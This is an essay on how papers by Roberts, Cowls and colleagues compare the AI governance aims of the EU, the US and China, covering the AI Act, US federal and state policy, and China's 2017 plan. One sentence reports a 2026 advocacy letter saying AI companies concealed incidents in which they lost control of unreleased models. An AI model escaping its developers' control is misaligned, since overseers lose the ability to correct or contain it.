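# Josh Cowls and co-authors on the AI governance aims of the EU, the US and China

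## The papers and their standard for a good AI society

Josh Cowls and Huw Roberts are digital ethics researchers who worked together at the Oxford Internet Institute. Between 2020 and 2022, they and several colleagues wrote a series of papers on how the European Union (EU), the United States and China plan to govern artificial intelligence (AI). By governance they meant all the ways public bodies, companies and individuals exercise authority over the technology. They examined what kind of society each government wanted AI to help bring about, and whether that society would be ethically good. More than 60 states had released policy documents on AI by 2021, and most comparisons of these documents focused on which country was ahead.

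### The papers

Roberts is the first author of each paper and Cowls the second. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher of information who led the group, and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo co-wrote all of them, with other colleagues who vary from paper to paper. The papers use "we" throughout, so readers can't credit any one judgement to Cowls alone.

The group began with China. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) examined the national AI plan that China's State Council issued in July 2017. On 24 March 2021 the group posted a preprint of a wider comparison, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares the EU and the US. *Science and Engineering Ethics* received it on 19 May 2021 and published it online on 12 November. Although the China–EU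 comparison had been made public earlier, *The Information Society* did not publish it online until September 2022, or in print until March 2023. The group revised it before publication: the final abstract mentions China's "common prosperity" policy, a slogan for spreading wealth more evenly that became prominent only in 2021. Readers can expect the paper's evidence to stop in 2022, despite its 2023 print date.

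Roberts later turned to Britain with Taddeo, Floridi and others, but without Cowls, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023).

### The gap that Cath and colleagues found

The group took the phrase "Good AI Society" from an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017). The article compared three 2016 reports from the White House, the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs and a science committee of the British House of Commons. Taddeo and Floridi co-wrote it, but Cowls did not. It came out in print in 2018, and later papers cite it by that year.

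Cath and colleagues praised much in the three reports. The White House had backed its report with a research plan. The European committee wanted a new agency for robotics and AI, a registration system for smart robots and a charter of conduct for the people who design them. The British committee proposed a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, which Cath and colleagues called an excellent idea. All five listed an affiliation with that institute. All three reports shared the values of transparency, accountability and a positive effect on the economy and society.

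They found no account in the three reports of how such values fit together with the duties of governments, companies and researchers in one long-term political vision. The American research plan was detailed but set goals only for federally funded research. The European committee treated AI as a component of robots and largely overlooked software without a body. "We need a social strategy for AI, not mere tactics," they wrote, though they conceded that none of the three reports may have aimed at such a vision. Two of the three came from parliamentary committees, which give advice and do not set national strategy, so the finding is better evidence that governments had not yet written a vision down than that they had none.

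Their own proposal was to build the vision around human dignity, though they acknowledged that many critics call dignity an empty concept. To give it content, they pointed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two pieces of EU law, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### What the authors mean by a Good AI Society

In the later papers, a Good AI Society is a government's long-term picture of the role that AI should play in society. This differs from a list of ethical principles, such as the well-known one Floridi and Cowls produced in 2019. They reduced 47 principles from six sets of AI guidelines to five: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and know who is accountable for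 it.

Two governments can sign the same five principles and still want different societies. Roberts and colleagues accept that Western governments had broadly converged on these principles, but argue that little can be learned from this. A principle guides policy only once a government has said which values underlie it and what should be done in practice. Official wording can also differ under the same heading. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) contrasts European guidelines, under which AI "must be fair", with Chinese ones, under which developers are asked to remove prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible".

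Assessing countries against the standard of a Good AI Society also differs from ranking their capacity. According to the authors, most earlier comparisons of AI strategies measured states' investment, data, hardware and skilled people. A country could lead on all of these measures while its government had no idea what it wanted AI for. The authors still consider capacity, but as a means, because a government without companies or skills of its own may be unable to carry out its vision.

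The authors are not quite consistent in how they use "Good AI Society". They mostly use it for whatever vision a government has, good or bad. But their conclusion also describes what is necessary for "a truly 'Good AI Society'", where the phrase means the ideal they judge those visions against, and that use requires a standard.

### Ethical pluralism

Roberts and colleagues adopt ethical pluralism, a middle position between absolutism and extreme relativism, both of which they reject. Ethical pluralism allows many valid visions of socially good AI, provided that each rests on values that people regard as desirable both nationally and internationally. They say these values probably include democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and care for the environment. Absolutism is the view that exactly one vision is valid, complete and correct, whatever a society's history or culture. Extreme relativists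 believe that no value is inherently good, so nobody can justifiably say anything substantive about the relative merits of different visions. In a footnote, Roberts and colleagues add that they believe in a universal moral minimum, a shared core that lets people from different traditions engage with one another.

They explain the idea with electrical plugs. Households around the world use 15 types, which share enough essential functions that adapters between them are possible. Similarly, two societies may both value privacy but interpret it differently, or rank it differently against other goods.

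The plug comparison works well for coexistence and for cooperation, where an adapter stands for something like an agreement on data transfers between two legal systems. It helps less with judging between visions. Everybody agrees on what a plug is for, but Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, a comparison of Chinese and European AI ethics, doubt that moral traditions have even that much in common. They see pluralism more as a difference over which questions are relevant than as different answers to one shared question. If they are right, two societies may lack the common function that makes an adapter possible. Some plugs are also safer than others, and Cowls and his co-authors would need this part of the comparison to call one vision better than another, but they do not develop it.

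Cowls and his co-authors acknowledge that pluralism gives no guidance on normative judgement, because it admits several valid interpretations of each value. They therefore add moral reasoning "based on our own ethical perspectives" to identify where they find a government's interpretation of a basic value undesirable. They also judge a vision's ethical desirability partly by whether the government is meeting its stated aims, or is likely to. On this basis, they conclude that the EU's approach to domestic governance is ethically better than that of the US.

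### Two countries in an epidemic

An invented case shows how much remains to be decided in the further step. Suppose two democracies, Arden and Belmar, both affirm privacy and public health, and an infectious disease reaches both. Arden puts health first, so its tracing app reports every close contact to the health ministry. A court oversees the ministry's use of the records, and the law requires their deletion after 30 days. Belmar puts privacy first, so its app keeps the list of contacts on the phone and warns only the phone's owner. As a result, Belmar's health ministry traces outbreaks more slowly and more people fall ill.

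A pluralist can say that neither country is wrong merely because it ranks the two goods differently from the other, since Cowls and his co-authors expressly allow differences in priority. (Public health is not on their list, but the list is open, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions health.) If Arden's government then kept the records permanently and let the police use them to find protesters, a pluralist could condemn that without sharing Belmar's ranking, because Arden would have given up one of its own professed values.

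Many other versions of Arden are possible between those two. The ministry might keep the records for a year, or share them with the tax office, and the authors don't say when ranking privacy low becomes abandoning it. The list also doesn't settle whether Arden or Belmar chose better. Anyone comparing them has to weigh infections against intrusion, and two people who accept all five values could weigh them differently.

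The word "privacy" is also open to interpretation. According to the World Economic Forum article, European guidelines protect personal data from both companies and the state, while Chinese guidelines protect it only from companies and leave the state with full access. A government that takes the second approach could build Arden's app with no deletion date and still claim to respect privacy. The judge must again decide whether this interpretation is valid or empty.

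A country can also have good aims and get poor results. Belmar might choose the more careful design and then lack the engineers to build it. As a real example, Roberts and colleagues note that EU countries struggled to develop and use their own contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, and take this as a sign that Europe's technological weakness undermines its values. They do not say how much a good aim counts when the result is poor.

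### Whether the list favours the EU

A critic may object that the authors' choice of standard decided the result in advance. They describe the EU's vision as resting on human dignity, privacy and democracy, and two of those three appear word for word on their own list of basic values. The EU had also chosen to compete on ethics, so a comparison by ethical standards may favour it. *The AI Global Order*, a paper from Queen Mary University of London, describes the Union as trying to establish itself as a leader of "ethical AI" while China and the US concentrated on capitalising on the technology. Floridi was also one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines, as the authors disclose in a footnote. Fung and Etienne raise a similar worry about AI ethics as a whole. They complain of a "presumed consensualism" around its principles, and observe that doctrines such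 as Kant's aspire to be universal but are not universal in practice.

Roberts and colleagues' best reply begins with their footnotes, which give each value a source outside the EU. For democracy, they point to the United Nations General Assembly, which has adopted at least one resolution on the subject every year since 1988. For human rights, they cite the Universal Declaration and a Confucian treatment of the subject; for the environment, the Paris Agreement with its 196 parties; and for privacy, work that includes an account based on the southern African idea of Ubuntu. They can add that the US professes much the same values. The Trump administration's AI website listed human rights, the rule of law and privacy among "American values", and Roberts and colleagues criticise American policy partly because it leaves rights in the US constitution exposed. They also apply the list to the EU,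 which they fault for ignoring the greenhouse gas emissions from training AI models and for failing to protect the privacy of groups as distinct from individuals.

This reply succeeds for each value individually but is much weaker as a defence of how the authors rank them. The EU and the US differ in their ranking, since the authors describe the EU as putting individual citizens first and the US as putting national competitiveness first. No United Nations resolution sets how much privacy a country should give up for faster growth. The list also omits prosperity, although governments everywhere regard it as desirable and it seems to pass the authors' own test. They treat innovation and investment mainly as means to ethical outcomes. A defender of the American approach could accept every value on the list, add prosperity as a sixth, and reach a different verdict by the same method. The charge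 that the authors covertly introduced European values is therefore too strong, but their conclusion depends on a weighting that they disclose as their own and never fully argue for.

### Method

Cowls and co-authors compare the EU and the US through official texts. The EU texts run from the European Parliament committee's draft report of 2016 to the draft AI Act of 2021, the EU's proposed regulation of AI by level of risk. The US texts run from the White House reports of 2016 to the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in early 2021. They ask what each side's vision is and what opportunities it gives up by pursuing that vision, how far practice matches the vision, and what follows for cooperation. In the China–EU paper, Roberts and colleagues ask instead about each strategy's high-level aims, how each government promotes AI in the public and private sectors, and whom the policies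 are meant to benefit. They draw on journalism, think-tank reports and other scholars' work to judge practice.

Cowls and his co-authors do not code the documents, that is, sort passages into fixed categories and count them, and they give no scores. By contrast, Jiang (2025), in *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, used a large language model to classify Chinese and European academic writing on AI ethics by the issues it raises and the remedies it proposes. Another researcher can rerun a classification of that kind to check the result, which is not possible with a reading. Cowls and his co-authors also state no rule for which documents they included. However, they wanted to know whether policy protects privacy well enough, and counting how often policymakers mention privacy would not show that.

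Official documents are also better evidence of what governments intend than of what they do. The AI Act was still a draft when the authors wrote, and they warned that lawmakers and member states could change it. The analysis can also miss topics that governments pass over. Andrea Pedeferri (2021), who summarised the EU–US paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, would have liked it to discuss independent auditing. The authors do object that the draft Act would let most providers of high-risk systems (those allowed only if certain requirements are met, because they could harm safety or rights) check their own compliance, but they do not discuss what outside auditors could do.

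The method also requires them to find a single vision in texts by many authors. The European one came largely from the Commission, the EU's executive. They assembled the American one from documents of the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, which did not agree even on what "American values" are. They report that disagreement as a weakness of American policy, and it may be one, but it is also a reason to doubt that "the US vision" existed in quite the form they judged.

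## The EU and the US: the argument that the EU's approach is ethically better

Cowls and his co-authors limit their verdict to how each government uses and controls AI at home. They find both ethical aims and growth in the American and EU visions, and judge the visions mainly by which of the two comes first.

### The two visions

In 2018 the European Commission set three priorities for AI: to raise industrial capacity, to prepare workers and welfare systems for change, and to build a legal and ethical framework that fits EU values. Its expert group then drew up seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", covering human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. These requirements were not binding, but the AI Act, drafted in April 2021, would be. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It would ban systems it deemed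 an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems would have duties on data, documentation, human oversight and security. Makers of limited-risk systems, such as those that generate deepfakes, would have to be open about what the systems are. For all other systems, the draft only encouraged voluntary codes. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

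American policy began in 2016, when the Obama White House described the government's role as facilitating innovation and regulating minimally. The Trump administration at first wanted no national plan, but in February 2019 it launched the American AI Initiative, an executive order that called for technological breakthroughs, fewer barriers to deployment, trained workers, public trust, and foreign markets open to American companies. In November 2020 it gave federal agencies guidance with ten principles, including fairness, transparency and safety, but also told them to avoid regulatory overreach. The National AI Initiative Act then put much the same aims into law and created offices and committees to coordinate research and advise the government.

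Roberts and colleagues argue that the EU may lose growth and competitiveness by concentrating on individual rights, and that the US leaves people exposed to harm from companies that put their own interests first.

### Positive and negative liberty

Cowls and his co-authors also describe the American vision in terms of two kinds of liberty. Negative liberty is freedom from interference by others, and positive liberty is the power to act and to make something of one's life. In their account, the US strategy gives little prominence to rules that protect individuals' negative liberty and aims instead to empower people and companies to benefit from AI, which they call positive liberty.

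These labels fit badly. Keeping regulators away from companies is the standard example of negative liberty, and Cowls and his co-authors describe American domestic policy as "classical liberalism", the tradition most closely tied to it. They also praise the EU for understanding rights as a means to collective wellbeing, which sounds closer to positive liberty.

The case for the EU does not depend on the labels, and the authors' claim makes more sense as one about whose freedom is protected, and from whom. A rule against secret face scanning reduces a shop's freedom from the state but increases a customer's freedom from the shop. American policy mostly protected the shop's freedom. It also had not fully given people the power to benefit from AI, since that takes skills. The authors cite a 2018 ranking that placed the US ninth of 25 advanced economies in readiness for automation.

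### Whether companies can regulate themselves

Cowls and his co-authors never set out their case for the EU's approach step by step, but it needs three premises: that companies left to regulate themselves do not protect basic values, that the EU is building enforceable rules while the US federal government is not, and that such rules will guide conduct even if authorities enforce them imperfectly. The conclusion that the EU's approach is ethically better also depends on how they themselves weigh protection against growth.

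Cowls and his co-authors argue against self-regulation using three terms from Floridi. Ethics washing is adopting superficial measures for show, ethics shopping is picking whichever framework justifies what a company already does, and ethics lobbying is using talk of ethics to delay regulation. They cite discrimination by face and emotion recognition systems as an actual harm. They also cite two other industries, credit rating before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and aviation before the Boeing 737 crashes. They take Google's firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its research on AI ethics, as evidence that internal critics can do little once they challenge a company's basic practices.

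These cases show that self-regulation can fail badly, but they are little evidence of how often it does, because Cowls and his co-authors chose failures. They also accept that customers, employees and investors may stop some bad practice. The Boeing case complicates their argument because Boeing had a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which had delegated much of the certification work to the company's own staff. The draft AI Act would have let most providers of high-risk systems check themselves in a similar way.

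Later events have strengthened the premise. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The organisations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

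The signatories campaign for regulation, so the White House's conduct may be better evidence. On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration probably would not have asked for this if it trusted companies to check themselves. But the commitments are voluntary, so they depend on the companies' cooperation.

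### Enforceable rules, and what they cost

When the EU–US paper came out, the EU's rules were still a draft, and the authors warned that passing it could take more than two years. In the US they found principles without legal force, a voluntary accountability framework from the government's audit office, and a blog post in which the Federal Trade Commission warned that the law already forbade racially biased algorithms. They considered the framework and the blog post promising but not typical.

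The EU did turn its draft into law, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, eight of its bans took effect in February 2025. They include bans on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Lawmakers also added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and that chapter has applied since August 2025.

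American federal policy has changed direction repeatedly since 2021 without producing a comparable law. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the changes up to May 2026. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order based on safety, civil rights, workers' rights and privacy. President Trump revoked it in 2025 and put nothing equivalent in its place, which shows how easily a new president can remove protections that rest on an executive order.

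Congress has been slow to replace orders with statutes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues report that three serious bills on the most advanced models were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. None is law, so the contrast between the EU and the US federal government still holds.

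A critic can accept the contrast and still object that the EU's rules restrict innovation too much. Cowls and his co-authors grant that this "could be valid", but reply that clear rules can encourage ethical innovation. They cite a 1995 article by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods. This reply depends on the rules being clear, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI have not been clear.

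The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that set out what a company should do. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

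Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the Council's final approval, gives the new dates. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for high-risk systems inside products will start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, but it adds a ninth ban, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

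Critics disagree about how much this changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the amendments mostly cosmetic, a way of buying time. CERRE, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, sees in them a clear political message that the EU now gives innovation more weight against rights and safety. Both can be right, since most of the duties remain in the text, but the EU, which Cowls and co-authors praised for putting citizens first, has made citizens wait longer for protection. It has also extended concessions for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones.

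### Whether imperfect enforcement is enough

The authors expected enforcement to be imperfect but thought it would still "effectively guide good behaviours and penalise the worst offenders". They gave most of the reasons for doubt themselves. Besides the internal checks, they worried that standards bodies would have to decide what value-laden terms in the Act mean in practice, even though civil society groups find it hard to take part in those bodies' work. They also cited a survey in which over half of small companies did not comply with the GDPR in 2019, a year after it took effect.

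Weak investment is another obstacle for the EU. A government can fine a foreign supplier but has little influence over what that supplier builds. Cowls and co-authors report that two EU investment bodies pledged €150 million for AI companies, while in the same period the US announced $1 billion for 12 research hubs in AI and quantum computing. The two sums fund different things, but critics had already called the EU's funding inadequate. CERRE still finds the EU far behind the US and China in AI research, development and deployment.

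More than five years after the draft, the duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, so nobody can say whether they work. The law may already have led some companies to prepare, but each postponement benefits those that waited.

In their defence, Cowls and his co-authors need only show that the EU will enforce its rules well enough to do better than a government that has none, and regulators and courts can act on even a weak rule. But the EU could do worse if a company certifies its own system carelessly and customers take the certificate as proof of safety, because the law would then have given official approval to ethics washing. The quality of the checks therefore matters more than the authors' comparison with the US suggests.

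### Gaps in the EU's vision

Even a fully enforced Act would have left out things that Cowls and his co-authors care about. They wanted a right to group privacy, which would protect people whom an algorithm groups together, even if it identifies none of them. For instance, an insurer might infer from anonymous location data that residents of one street have poor health and raise prices for all of them. Besides raising group privacy and the emissions from training, they criticised the draft for looking at risk one system and one person at a time. It addressed a recommender system that manipulates a user but not one that polarises public debate. It also did not cover military AI, which several member states' armed forces were already developing.

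Lawmakers have narrowed some of these gaps. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act now defines "systemic risk" to include harm to "the society as a whole". But the definition covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which excludes ordinary recommender systems. The ban on social scoring protects groups as well as individuals, but the ban on inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data covers only systems that categorise people individually. The Act still exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

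### Uneven protection within the EU and the US

Cowls and co-authors warned both the EU and the US about internal fragmentation, meaning that people under one government get unequal protection and unequal benefit from AI. In the EU, they worried most about benefit. Western member states had AI strategies and money, while most in the east and south did not, and Finland ranked 55 places above Croatia in an index of governments' readiness for AI. The authors hoped that the AI Act would at least make protection uniform. In the US, protection varied because some cities had acted where the federal government had not.

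American states have since done much more. CERRE describes four of them:

| State | Main content of its AI law |
|---|---|
| Colorado (2024, rewritten May 2026) | At first, duties to manage the risk of discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and credit. The rewrite dropped risk management and impact assessments and lets consumers ask for human review |
| California (2025) | The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
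| Texas (2025) | Bans on AI that encourages self-harm or crime and on its use for unlawful discrimination, with limits on public bodies |
| New York (2026) | Duties close to California's, apparently to reduce friction between the two states |

The Trump administration has tried to override such laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a spending bill. The president then ordered systematic challenges to state laws, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would pre-empt them.

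A federal override of state laws would end fragmentation, but Cowls and co-authors objected to fragmentation because it leaves some people unprotected. Removing California's law without a federal replacement would make protection equal by lowering it in California. The three bills now in Congress avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in force.

### Face recognition in a public square

Under the 2021 draft, police in an EU city could not have used the cameras in its main square to check every passer-by against a watchlist unless they were looking for a missing child, facing a terrorist threat or pursuing a serious crime with a judge's prior approval. The ban applied only to law enforcement, so it would not have stopped a department store on the square from doing the same at its doors. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, was disappointed that the draft did not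 stop remote biometric surveillance altogether.

In the US, whether the police or a store could use face recognition depended on the city. San Francisco had suspended its own government's use in 2019, which stopped the city's police but not stores. Portland had banned private use, including by stores. Neither city could bind federal agents, and White House officials had criticised states that considered bans. San Francisco's police faced a stricter rule than the EU proposed for police in Europe, but the EU's rule had the advantage that it would protect people in every city.

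The European Parliament later voted for a full ban on live biometric surveillance but gave way in the final negotiations, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The law now in force still prohibits police from routinely scanning everyone in the square, but it allows them to use live identification in three situations: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours.

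*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that the exceptions do not apply automatically. Each member state must pass its own law specifying which exceptions it will use and for which crimes, so FPF expects practice to diverge. Police might scan passers-by live in one member state but not in a neighbouring one.

The ban also doesn't cover identification after the event. Police who search yesterday's recordings are using a high-risk system, as is the store that scans its customers, and the Act's duties for such systems now start only in December 2027. Other laws apply in the meantime. FPF cites Dutch and Italian fines in cases connected with Clearview AI, a face-search company, where the Dutch authority refused to accept an interest in fighting crime as grounds for processing biometric data.

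According to CERRE, Texas now forbids public authorities to use AI for biometric identification. But the US has no general federal AI statute, so Americans' protection from such identification in a public square still depends largely on where they are.

### Whether "laissez-faire" still describes US policy

CERRE argues that the US has moved closer to the Chinese model, in which companies serve the state's objectives. It places governments on two scales, one for how far the state controls AI directly and one for how concentrated private power is. The safety parts of the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration issued in July 2025 look like deregulation, but the plan also sets out federal action on energy, data centres, chips, software, standards and exports, all to win a race against China. CERRE also considers whether the largest companies have captured the government, but finds this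 less convincing because they have so small a role in the plan.

Events since May 2026 support CERRE's view. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Director of National Intelligence would lead the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and colleagues also remark that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, developers of the most advanced models already need something like permission to release them.

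"Laissez-faire" is therefore out of date as a description of how the US treats frontier AI companies, but the paper's other description, that the US puts national competitiveness first, has held up better. A government can direct an industry closely to strengthen the country and still do little for someone refused a loan by an algorithm. Federal protection for that person still comes mainly from older consumer and anti-discrimination laws, and Cowls and his co-authors criticised the American approach for this lack of dedicated safeguards.

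## China and the EU: innovation, common prosperity and fundamental rights

The group's study of China, published online in June 2020, focuses on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which the State Council, China's chief administrative body, issued in 2017. In 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. More than 280 million people in China watched the match live, and two government insiders called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the US into the space race.

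### The 2017 plan

Earlier Chinese plans had treated AI as one useful technology among many. The AIDP gave it a strategy of its own, with goals in three steps:

| By | Target value of the core AI industry | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) | Keep up with other major powers; set first ethical norms and rules |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan (about $58 billion) | A "major breakthrough" in basic theory; lead the world in some applications; put ethical standards into law |
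| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion) | Become the world's centre of AI innovation; update laws and standards for new problems |

Roberts and colleagues describe the plan as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached, because Beijing expects companies and local governments to carry out most of it. Beijing named a few large companies as national champions, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Alibaba for smart cities. Champions get preference in bidding for contracts and easier access to finance. Local politicians serve short terms and win promotion through economic results, so they have good reason to follow Beijing's lead. The city of Tianjin set up a $5 billion AI fund at about the time the plan came out. Local officials also expect the central government to rescue failed projects, which encourages waste.

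The plan lists three areas where AI could help China. The first is international competition. China spends about a third as much as the US on its military and hopes that AI will let it leap ahead without matching American budgets. It has also called for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which would still allow it to develop and build them. Cowls and his co-authors think propaganda may be part of the motive.

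The second area is economic growth, which needs a new source because China's labour force stopped growing around 2012. The authors warned that automation would probably widen inequality in the short term. Reports suggested that robots had already replaced 200,000 workers in the city of Dongguan alone.

The plan's third heading, social governance, proposes AI for public services strained by an ageing population and a damaged environment. Courts have tried software that finds similar past cases for a judge and alerts the judge's superiors if a ruling departs from them. The government also counts citizens' moral conduct as part of social governance, and the authors' main ethical worries begin with this.

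### Principles without independent courts

In June 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight principles for AI. The principles put the common well-being of humanity first and also mention human rights, privacy, fairness and transparency. Roberts and colleagues saw a resemblance to Western principles but expected China's different institutions to produce different results. They judged China's efforts to be at an early stage, consisting mostly of high-level statements with few measures to put them into practice.

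Cowls and his co-authors used privacy to test this. A 2018 Chinese national standard defined sensitive personal information more broadly than the GDPR does. It was nominally voluntary, but Baidu and the payment company Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies because they had not complied with its spirit. It also had wide exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests". The GDPR has a public-interest exemption too, and Cowls and his co-authors admit that it is poorly defined. They say the difference lies in the courts, because European judges can rule against a government that applies the exemption too broadly, whereas Chinese judges answer to the legislature and in practice to the Communist Party.

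Cowls and his co-authors thought China was unlikely to write protection from the government into law soon. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, does apply to state bodies, but it leaves higher authorities to correct the bodies that break it. The authors' point about courts has therefore held up better than their forecast.

### The comparison with the EU

In the China–EU paper, Roberts and colleagues compare the two strategies' aims, methods and intended beneficiaries. They say China's strategy focuses primarily on innovation, with a more recent emphasis on common prosperity, while the EU's seeks ethical outcomes by protecting the fundamental rights guaranteed by EU law, such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. They also consider where each could learn from the other and make recommendations to policymakers on both sides. Looking for lessons in both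 directions fits their ethical pluralism, since the EU would have little to learn if its vision were the only valid one.

Chinese descriptions are similar. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, calls the EU's model of legislation "grounded in fundamental rights" and China's "development-oriented".

A government could, however, pursue innovation as hard as China does and still respect every right on the EU's list, because innovation is a goal and rights limit what anyone may do to people in pursuit of it. The contrast becomes a moral disagreement only where the two conflict, for instance when a company could build a better product from data that people have not agreed to share.

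### Common prosperity as an ethical aim

As an aim for AI policy, spreading wealth more evenly addresses the danger of inequality that the authors described in 2020. It can also fairly be called ethical by their own test, because the EU–US paper lists justice among its basic values and most people everywhere would like the poor to share in growth.

A right differs from common prosperity because each person holds it and can invoke it even when the majority would gain from ignoring it. A case in the 2020 study shows the difference, though it predates the slogan's prominence. WeDoctor, a health company backed by Tencent, was one of 130 companies that signed agreements with local governments to give rural people free check-ups, including heart traces and blood tests. The results went to WeDoctor's cloud, linked to a personal identification number, without the patients' consent. The company used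 them to train AI products, one of which suggests diagnoses and treatments to village doctors.

The scheme looks good by the standard of common prosperity. China had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, roughly half the average for the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and villages had the greatest need. Cowls and his co-authors also consider a "duty of easy rescue", the principle that people should help others when they can do so with little sacrifice. Sharing anonymised test results might fall under this duty.

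They still find the Chinese approach to health data unethical. They argue that if a system gives too much weight to individuals, the individuals can agree to share more, but if it gives too much weight to society, it overrides people who then have no easy way to correct it. The first claim is a little optimistic, since a medical database can fail because too few people bother to agree. A legislature could reasonably require some sharing, with safeguards and a court to enforce them. The second claim is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on ranking the individual above the group. Even a villager who supports common prosperity needs someone to complain to if she thinks WeDoctor has misused her results.

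### Xinjiang and social credit

The goal of common prosperity could sometimes support the case for state surveillance. Fung and Etienne describe a Chinese system that cross-checks government databases for suspicious property transfers and land deals by officials. Corrupt officials take wealth from everyone else, so a government committed to sharing wealth has a reason to watch them.

That reasoning does not extend to Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities use face recognition and phone apps to track the local Uyghur population. Roberts and colleagues call these programmes clearer and more problematic evidence of internal surveillance with AI than ordinary smart-city policing. The government portrays Uyghurs as potential dissidents or terrorists, which is an argument about security, not spreading wealth. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the German China research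 institute MERICS, finds genuine concern for AI ethics in the country alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.

But common prosperity provides no ground for objecting to the tracking of Uyghurs in Xinjiang either. If the state raised Uyghurs' incomes and kept tracking them, it would have fully met that aim. Explaining why the tracking wrongs them requires another value, such as privacy or non-discrimination. Common prosperity can therefore add to a list of rights but can't replace it.

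Cowls and his co-authors are more cautious about social credit, the collection of schemes that rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct. In 2020 they found national blacklists, local schemes and private ones, mostly unconnected, rather than the single national system Western journalists often describe. Some local trials relied on little more than pen and paper. The national blacklists named people who had broken existing laws, but those laws are often vague, and the Party could use one against "disturbing the social order" to punish free speech. The authors attribute that danger more to the political and legal system than to social credit itself. Local scores could use even vaguer criteria, such as Fuzhou's, which considered whether a person was hard-working and conscientious.

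Cowls and his co-authors also question reports of public approval for the social credit system. One nationwide survey found strong support, but because of problems with its translation of "social credit system", they suspect that many respondents did not know what it was.

### Whether culture explains the difference

Fung and Etienne compare the Chinese committee's eight principles with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. They argue that the Chinese text mostly promotes good conduct, while the European one mostly prohibits harm. Under fairness, the EU names people at risk of discrimination because of gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese principles call for upgrading all industries and reducing regional disparities. So China's AI ethics already included a distributive aim much like common prosperity in 2019, two years before the slogan became prominent.

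Chinese privacy guidelines bind companies but not the state, which Cowls and his co-authors attribute to public trust in the state. They say this trust is rooted in a Confucian tradition of respect for the heads of family and state, and that decades of growth have strengthened it, so Chinese citizens readily accept what Europeans would find shocking.

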